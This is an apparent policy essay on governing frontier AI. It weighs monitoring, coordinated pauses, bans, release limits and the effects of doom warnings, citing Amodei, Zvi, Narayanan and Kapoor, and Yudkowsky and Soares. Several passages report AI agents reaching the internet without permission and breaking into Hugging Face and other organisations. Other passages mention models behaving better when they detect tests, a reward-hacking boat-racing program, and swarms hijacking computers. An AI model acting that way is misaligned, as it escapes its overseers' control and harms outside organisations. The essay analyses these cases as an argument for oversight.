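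In September, OpenAI responded to the same kind of evidence by pausing almost immediately and resuming after tests and repairs. That is much closer to calibrated monitoring. The stricter response was reasonable even without the publicity, because OpenAI knew by then what agents with internet access could do. OpenAI may also have been reacting to public alarm, since Coxon had resigned less than two weeks before the pause began.

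The shelved release is the best example of testing before harm, because OpenAI apparently acted on the results before the public could use the model. It is still unclear whether an earlier commitment forced that decision or executives judged the results bad enough at the time. If they used their judgement, other executives could release a model with similar results, and so could the same executives if a rival were about to release a better one.

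OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. A stronger rule would require an outside team to confirm the repairs first, as aviation regulators do before a grounded aircraft flies again. The assessors named in November could do that work, but their published terms give them no power to keep a training run stopped.

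## What can monitoring miss, and does that justify a slowdown or a ban?

An assessor with the power to stop a training run would still have to notice the danger in time, and a company that stopped might lose its place to a rival. People who want to slow AI development, or ban part of it, argue that better monitoring can't solve these problems. They are right about some of the problems, but not all.

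### Harm that comes early or fast

Monitoring that begins when a company releases a model would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test. Dario Amodei wants the law to require monitoring to begin earlier, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the danger to the public was unacceptable. These rules would close most of the gap in principle, but evaluators would have to repeat their checks throughout a training run because the model keeps changing.

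Some models also behave better when they detect a test, so evaluators need to compare test results with the models' behaviour in ordinary use and with evidence from their internal workings.

Harm can also happen faster than people can respond. Hugging Face took about two days to shut out OpenAI's agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

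The best reply is to decide on a response beforehand and automate it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight Institute cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. An AI company could similarly cut off every agent in a test as soon as one of them contacts an outside address. But a stock exchange controls the market it halts, whereas nobody can stop all the agents at once when they are running on thousands of strangers' computers. The automatic stop therefore has to work before they get out.

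### Losing control without an incident

People can also lose control gradually, without any event that a company would report to an incident register. Suppose a city lets an AI system draft decisions on housing claims, then recommend them, and finally make them. Each step saves money and nobody complains. Ten years later, no official remembers how to decide a claim, so the city can't switch the system off.

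Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow harms more important than a machine takeover, and they blame these harms on people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. They doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* argues that they could if they accumulate.

One remedy is to measure trends as well as incidents. The city could record how often officials overrule the system, and each year have them decide a sample of claims without it. Existing records are a poor substitute because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports and so mostly contains what journalists found newsworthy.

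Even with good figures, people would disagree about how much dependence is too much. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, which less advanced AI can also cause. Slower progress might help more, by giving institutions time to notice what they are giving up.

### Companies that report late

One response to companies that disclose break-ins late is to require outside inspections. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an American bill, GAAIA, that would require frontier developers to hire government-licensed auditors. A recent Illinois law has auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Under GAAIA, they would also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and recommend changes if they aren't. But the version that Transformer examined gave nobody the power to make the company follow those recommendations.

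In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports audited risk reports but doubts a law could define them in a way that a determined company couldn't game. He says even Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another that it treats as the real one. Auditors who can read internal records would make such gaming harder, but they would still need to know which records to ask for.

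### Rivals that make stopping expensive

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't adequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is the situation in which the old promise would have been hardest to keep. Better monitoring wouldn't have solved this problem, because a company can understand a danger and still carry on when a rival is close behind.

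Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. Anthropic has accepted some delay, however. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and the difference may reflect how much delay he thinks a company can accept on its own.

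Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a month if both go slowly, but 1 if both race, because racing causes accidents. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 instead of 3.

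Inspection can change this. Suppose each company promises to go slowly for a year, but starts racing as soon as it learns that the other has cheated. If one cheats from the start and is caught after *k* months, it gains 4 in each of those months and 1 in each remaining month, for a total of 3*k* + 12. It would gain 36 if both kept the promise, so cheating gains more only if *k* is greater than 8. Inspectors who took six months to discover the cheating would therefore be fast enough.

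The example assumes that nobody can gain an unbeatable lead in those months. If a cheat could build a system that its rivals could never match, or that nobody could control, inspectors would have to catch the cheat before it finished building the system.

Politicians apply similar reasoning to countries, as when Trump declares that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues reply that an AI race endangers everyone in it, because a rival could overtake the leader, the race could lead to war, and the winner could lose control of what it had built. They also think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, part of the objection to slowing down comes from fear of a race that the United States could itself provoke.

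### A ban, a slower pace and limits on release

In public debate, people often confuse three measures that are stronger than monitoring. A ban on building AI and a slowdown both restrict what companies develop. Limits on release let companies build a system and use it themselves, but restrict who else may use it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Existing models could stay in use. The statement doesn't explain how to recognise a project that is about to produce superintelligence, who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or who would enforce the ban.

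Yudkowsky and Soares would stop development much earlier, because they think nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes fatal. They say in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Their book proposes an international treaty that would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods. They think states should be prepared to destroy a forbidden data centre if the state that built it ignored every warning.

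The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is far more modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down now.

Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the letter and considers its restraint a strength, since people can agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that it is time for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one count Zvi quotes, only about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but the signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki.

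Soares thinks the letter is too soft. In comments that Zvi quotes, he says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If they disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. But no one can currently close the whole AI industry the way an owner can close a bridge, which is a good reason to develop the tools that the signatories want.

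Amodei's September essay calls for a slowdown in three steps. First, companies would allow embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

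He doesn't want to halt training altogether. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

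In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As Zvi points out, these are separate objections. A pause by American companies alone may be infeasible if China continues, but we can't infer from that whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone.

Elon Musk supports Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubts research will slow. He suggests companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would leave the most capable systems available only to the companies that built them.

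The July attack is a useful test of these proposals, but only a rough one, because nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved under different rules.

| If this had been in force | Likely effect on OpenAI's July test |
|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | None, because the models fell far short of it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | OpenAI probably couldn't have trained the models |
| The tools that the July letter requests | None, unless somebody had already decided to use them |
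| Embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes | They might have understood the earlier warnings |
| Limits on release | None, because the attack came from inside the company |

### How anyone could check, and who has refused

Limits on release are the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether the public has access to a model. They can't easily tell whether a company is using the model internally or a thief has copied it.

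Checking that AI companies have slowed down requires people working inside them. Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. They could read the records of a company's experiments to see whether it was using a new model for research during the waiting period. He says, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". A limit on the whole industry's rate of progress would be harder to check, because it requires an agreed measure of capability and a company close to the limit would have a reason to make its models look weaker than they are.

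A ban on building requires the most intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to find the chips and establish what they were computing, which physical evidence alone can't show. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that watching data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban on publishing research partly answers this, because training costs would fall more slowly with fewer new methods, but forbidding scientists to publish is also draconian.

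The two governments whose agreement matters most have rejected Amodei's plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused to slow down, and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with strict controls on chip exports to China, so that China can't catch up in the meantime. China is unlikely to admit inspectors as part of a plan to keep it behind.

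Both governments have been more open to smaller steps. They have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American government refuses to slow development, but in June it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

Congress may try to go further when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

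### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands. It includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing weights. They argue that it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If most products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one exposes every product built on it. Similarly, worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran it. Nonproliferation would also leave only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs. And a society that relied on keeping models out of the wrong hands would be badly prepared if somebody stole the weights.

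This is a strong argument against licences that only the largest companies can obtain. It is weaker against a waiting period for frontier models, which would delay the leaders and might let smaller companies catch up.

The two men would rather make society more resilient, and they think many ways of doing so help whichever view of AI is right. Governments could fund research on risks, build early-warning systems, require reports of harm, protect whistleblowers and encourage security workers to use AI to defend software. Restricting access to dangerous materials hinders a bioterrorist whether or not he had help from an AI model.

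Other measures, such as publishing models' weights and encouraging competition, would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while staying ready to change course, but changing course is difficult once a developer has published a model's weights.

Companies disagree about open models too. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter on the subject in July. The company said it had never advocated a ban on models with published weights, but Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

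Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some uncertainty about AI may be temporary. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no measurement today can show how future crises will end. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, since research might show that the true risk is zero. If so, governments should fund better evidence before they restrict people's freedom.

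But astronomers could study the asteroid without making it more dangerous. AI companies keep building more capable systems while researchers study the existing ones, so the evidence may be out of date by the time it arrives. Slower development would give the research a better chance of keeping up, so people who want more evidence have a reason to consider it.

### Failures that nobody recovers from

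A hospital with a generator can get through a power cut, but no preparation for recovery would help if people permanently lost control of their future, the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience includes prevention as well as recovery, since limits on what AI agents can do might stop a dangerous system before it became powerful enough to defeat those limits. This is a good answer for systems that defenders can still match, but it isn't enough for a system that could outwit every defender. For that case, they have to rely on their prediction that nobody will build such a system in the foreseeable future.

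If that prediction has even a small chance of being wrong, the possible loss is so large that monitoring would have to catch almost every dangerous system in time. That is a reason for governments to be able to stop development before anyone builds such a system. It doesn't show that they should stop it today, because a ban that important countries ignored would do harm without removing the danger.

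### Where the positions overlap

Monitoring can determine when a slowdown begins and ends. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, so the developer that reported the danger doesn't fall behind. Everyone resumes after putting precautions in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

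A scheme like this could have helped in 2026 if it had also covered unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May. If OpenAI had been required to tell its competitors, Anthropic might have checked its own tests and found out sooner that its models had been breaking into real organisations since April.

People with different views could accept parts of this scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems and mandatory reports of harm. Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that companies have spent enough time on safety, and Zvi would make a company pause frontier training until it could pass the required tests. Supporters of the October 2025 statement would need evidence from tests and monitoring to establish the scientific consensus that could end their ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would need inspectors to enforce their treaty, but they wouldn't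 wait for a failed test before stopping, because they don't expect a reliable warning.

The parties would still have to agree on what happens when the evidence is unclear. If development may continue until someone demonstrates a danger, it will continue when a test misses that danger. If development must stop until someone demonstrates safety, as the October 2025 statement demands for superintelligence, an inconclusive test keeps it stopped. An agreement could use both rules, allowing ordinary products by default but requiring positive evidence of safety before an AI system takes over designing its successors.

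## Do warnings of doom help or hinder a sensible response?

Any agreement to slow or even inspect AI development needs public support, and many campaigners seek that support by warning that AI could kill everyone. Their critics think these warnings make a sensible response less likely. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about smoking, disease and dangerous driving, and a few researchers have tested warnings about AI.

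### Why some dangers frighten people more than others

In the 1970s and 1980s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to judge the risks of various activities and technologies. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League's members ranked them 22nd. The experts' judgements roughly followed annual deaths.

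Other people's judgements depended more on how much they dreaded a danger and how unfamiliar it was. People dread a danger most when they feel they can't control it and it could kill many of them at once. Dangers are most unfamiliar when they are new, invisible and poorly understood. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded something, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

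AI has nearly all of the qualities that make people fear a technology, so we should expect many people to fear it even if the danger were small. But a system that could escape human control would have the same qualities. Public fear is therefore weak evidence either way about how dangerous AI is.

Slovic also noticed that a small accident can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody either, and treating it as a sign of worse to come makes sense if more capable systems would fail in a similar way. Researchers can investigate whether they would.

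### What a frightening message changes

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, one group saw a more frightening message than a comparison group, and the researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of the people who saw it scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if it had no effect.

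Frightening messages worked better when they told people that the recommended action would help or that they were able to take it. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one, although the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways. Messages also worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, but this comparison rests on only 21 samples.

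One influential theory predicts that warnings do worse when people see no way to act. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that, in this theory, people who feel threatened deal with the danger if they see a credible remedy, and otherwise deal with their fear by avoiding the message or playing the danger down. The combined results support only a mild version of this, since messages without a remedy still worked, but less well. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers oppose frightening messages, arguing that they trigger defensive reactions and succeed only in very rare cases.

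People may also change their minds without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It tested a flipchart about tetanus, and uptake was no different with the frightening content than without it.

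These findings apply to AI only loosely. A frightened person can get vaccinated against tetanus but can't stop an AI training run. The closest equivalent to vaccination is a political act, such as asking a representative to support a law on reporting AI incidents. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* didn't suggest anything an ordinary reader could do, so it probably moved the public less than it would have if it had included a request.

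### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

The philosophical argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms rests partly on a factual claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one with both Americans and Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats. Others read the same number about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

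As expected, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The second experiment gives the distraction argument some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

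The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software. They are much weaker evidence about legislators and budgets. A survey participant can give two dangers high ratings, but a committee with time for ten hearings a year has to choose between them. Months of news coverage might also have a different effect from five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

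Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that some people who worry about extinction have had the opposite fear, and avoided talking about everyday concerns because these might push extinction off the agenda. It argues that this was a mistake, because the public already worries about job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance. It cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI, on balance, even less favorably than ICE, the country's immigration enforcement agency. Much of that hostility probably has little to do with extinction.

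### The charge that alarm backfires

Steven Pinker's letter to Scott Alexander appeared under a line saying that "doomerism may be counterproductive". As IT之家 summarises the letter, he thinks that playing up doomsday does nothing to prevent the AI dangers he does take seriously. He had already argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who expect the world to end have little reason to make sacrifices for its future. He added that false alarms can themselves be dangerous, as when American fears of an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles fed the nuclear arms race.

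The health studies count against the general claim that fear makes people give up. The claim is more plausible for warnings that present disaster as almost certain and give the reader nothing to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are not fatalists, since they campaign for a treaty, but their readers may still give up. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to testing fatalism, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

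Fear can also drive people to violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. This suggests that fear of AI was part of the motive, though the allegations had not been proven in court. He had also posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence", and many other people in AI safety also condemned the attack.

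One attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, since vast numbers of people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. Transformer suggests the attack may have been foreseeable because the movement raised the alarm before building a broad coalition through which angry people could act politically. That is speculation, but it fits the finding that frightening messages work best when they also give people something useful to do.

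Ball is more concerned about who benefits from these warnings. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that they present AI as dangerous precisely because it is the product of their genius. On this view, warning people about AI also helps the companies advertise it.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends the charge to campaigners outside the companies. He argues that they wanted to slow the race but sped it up by insisting that human-level AI was about to arrive, which gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

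ChatGPT's success may explain the surge in investment, as Swoboda and colleagues argue, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI was founded. According to Transformer, fears of the kind Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* were part of the motivation, and Pinker finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. This is the best evidence for Marcus's charge, but it concerns a few wealthy and technically skilled readers who, unlike most voters, could respond to a warning by building the technology themselves.

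Alarm may also draw attention away from ordinary engineering. A column on the South African technology site ITWeb objects to saying that an AI system has "gone rogue", because the phrase presents a failure of design or supervision as a machine acting alone. People gave the system its permissions, the column argues, so investigators should ask who granted them and why. This is good advice for the July attack, but investigators who looked only at passwords and permissions would miss what the agents had learned in training.

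### What warnings have achieved

In 2023 the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* answers with a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle justifies investigating the danger, though not every way of publicising it.

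The same article notes that the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, Britain announced the body that is now the AI Security Institute, which ran the GPT-6 Astra simulation three years later. ChatGPT might have prompted governments to act anyway. But an institute that tests the most advanced models for severe dangers looks like a response to warnings of catastrophe, and its measurements are the kind of evidence that calibrated monitoring needs.

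The events of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Ball finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, set off a political scramble, since his claims were not new. Within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators. The promises seem to have been made in alarm, but the evaluators should produce better evidence than any resignation could. Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit, because the reports on the July attack had come out only two weeks before he resigned.

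Warnings can also cause a backlash. In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, the issue then became polarised, and by 2025 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But his administration had just taken office and was hostile to regulation, so it might have taken that line whatever campaigners had said.

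Sceptics have contributed to the polarisation too. Alexander accuses Pinker of spreading claims that people who fear AI are paranoid or can't be trusted because they live unconventionally. Pinker denies attacking him and says he is criticising ideas. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander still calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", and new evidence is less likely to change anyone's mind once a dispute is about honour.

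### When nothing happens

In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. People called this the Y2K problem, and some predicted that power, banking and transport would collapse. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger was a hoax.

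We would expect a quiet New Year if the danger was never serious, but also if it was serious and engineers had repaired the important systems. To tell which was true, we need to know what engineers found when they tested systems beforehand, and what happened to systems nobody had repaired. Some faults were real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because of a date error. But countries such as Italy and Russia, which prepared late and spent much less, also suffered few serious failures. Some of the money spent elsewhere was therefore probably wasted, although those countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

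ITWeb argues that apocalyptic language about Y2K made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control. That may be true of the language, but people who were frightened still knew what to repair and repaired it. Y2K was also unusually easy to act on, because engineers knew the cause and the deadline, and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. There is no equivalent way to test how an AI model would behave once it became capable of taking over.

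Successful prevention could look like a false alarm with AI too. If OpenAI had kept its cyber tests paused after the warning of 5 July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, and some managers would have complained about a costly delay over a few strange messages. To defend such a decision later, a company needs a record of what it found and repaired. Without that record, each disaster it prevents makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

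### Fear from inside the industry

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, tried to describe a reasonable amount of fear in his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compares people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find real creatures.

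Clark has two main reasons for being afraid. One is that AI systems pursue goals that don't quite match what people want. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles, hitting the same targets for points and repeatedly setting the boat on fire. Clark sees no real difference between that program and a language model that learns to maximize a confusing score for helpfulness. The other reason is that AI had begun, with increasing autonomy, to write parts of the tools and training systems for its successors.

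Clark is less careful in his bedroom story than in his reasons. A person who turns on the light should be ready to find either a creature or a pile of clothes, but Clark says anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that such language can make speculative minds seem vivid, but says researchers have yet to establish how much difference this makes. Clark says his policy ideas don't depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware.

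Those ideas are modest. He wants people in the industry to spend less time persuading the public of their own theories and more time listening, including to unions and religious leaders. He also wants anxious people to demand evidence from AI companies. Those worried about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and those worried about misaligned systems should force them to publish details about such systems. He expects a crisis that would make bolder action politically easier, and he wants the reporting rules to exist before it comes.

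In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in one country around 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether these people were hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use them, and whether they would cause mass unemployment or destabilise the world in less direct ways. Amodei thinks powerful AI raises all these questions and that it would be absurd to dismiss them.

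But he also rejects "doomerism", meaning treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about the risk in a quasi-religious way. He calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. In his view, people who argue that training must produce power-seeking systems mistake a neat theory for proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing, instead of pursuing one narrow goal. He still worries that some of those motivations could be destructive. He suggests that science fiction about machines rebelling, which is part of the training data, might make a model more likely to rebel. If so, stories of doom could slightly increase that risk.

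In January, Amodei wanted limited rules that would do as little collateral damage as possible while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. By September he was calling for a slowdown. That change fits his earlier position, because the July attack was stronger evidence than anything he had in January. But he was also writing days after Coxon's resignation had made a slowdown popular.

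An obvious objection to both essays is that their authors sell the technology. Investors will like hearing a company compare its future product to a nation of geniuses. ITWeb complains that firms promising extraordinary capabilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how to govern those capabilities, and that AI's dangers have become another reason to ask for money. It compares the industry with tobacco companies, whose internal documents exposed efforts to weaken public health measures. The comparison is imperfect, since tobacco companies denied that their product was deadly, while Anthropic's leaders say theirs might be. It would fit better if a company talked about distant dangers to hide present ones.

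Their financial interest is a good reason to distrust claims that only Anthropic can check, such as how much its models speed up its own research. It is a weaker reason to reject Clark's proposal, because outsiders would receive the data and could use it to show he was wrong. Large companies can afford to comply with reporting rules more easily than small ones, so the rules might give Anthropic an advantage. Legislators could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to developers of frontier models.
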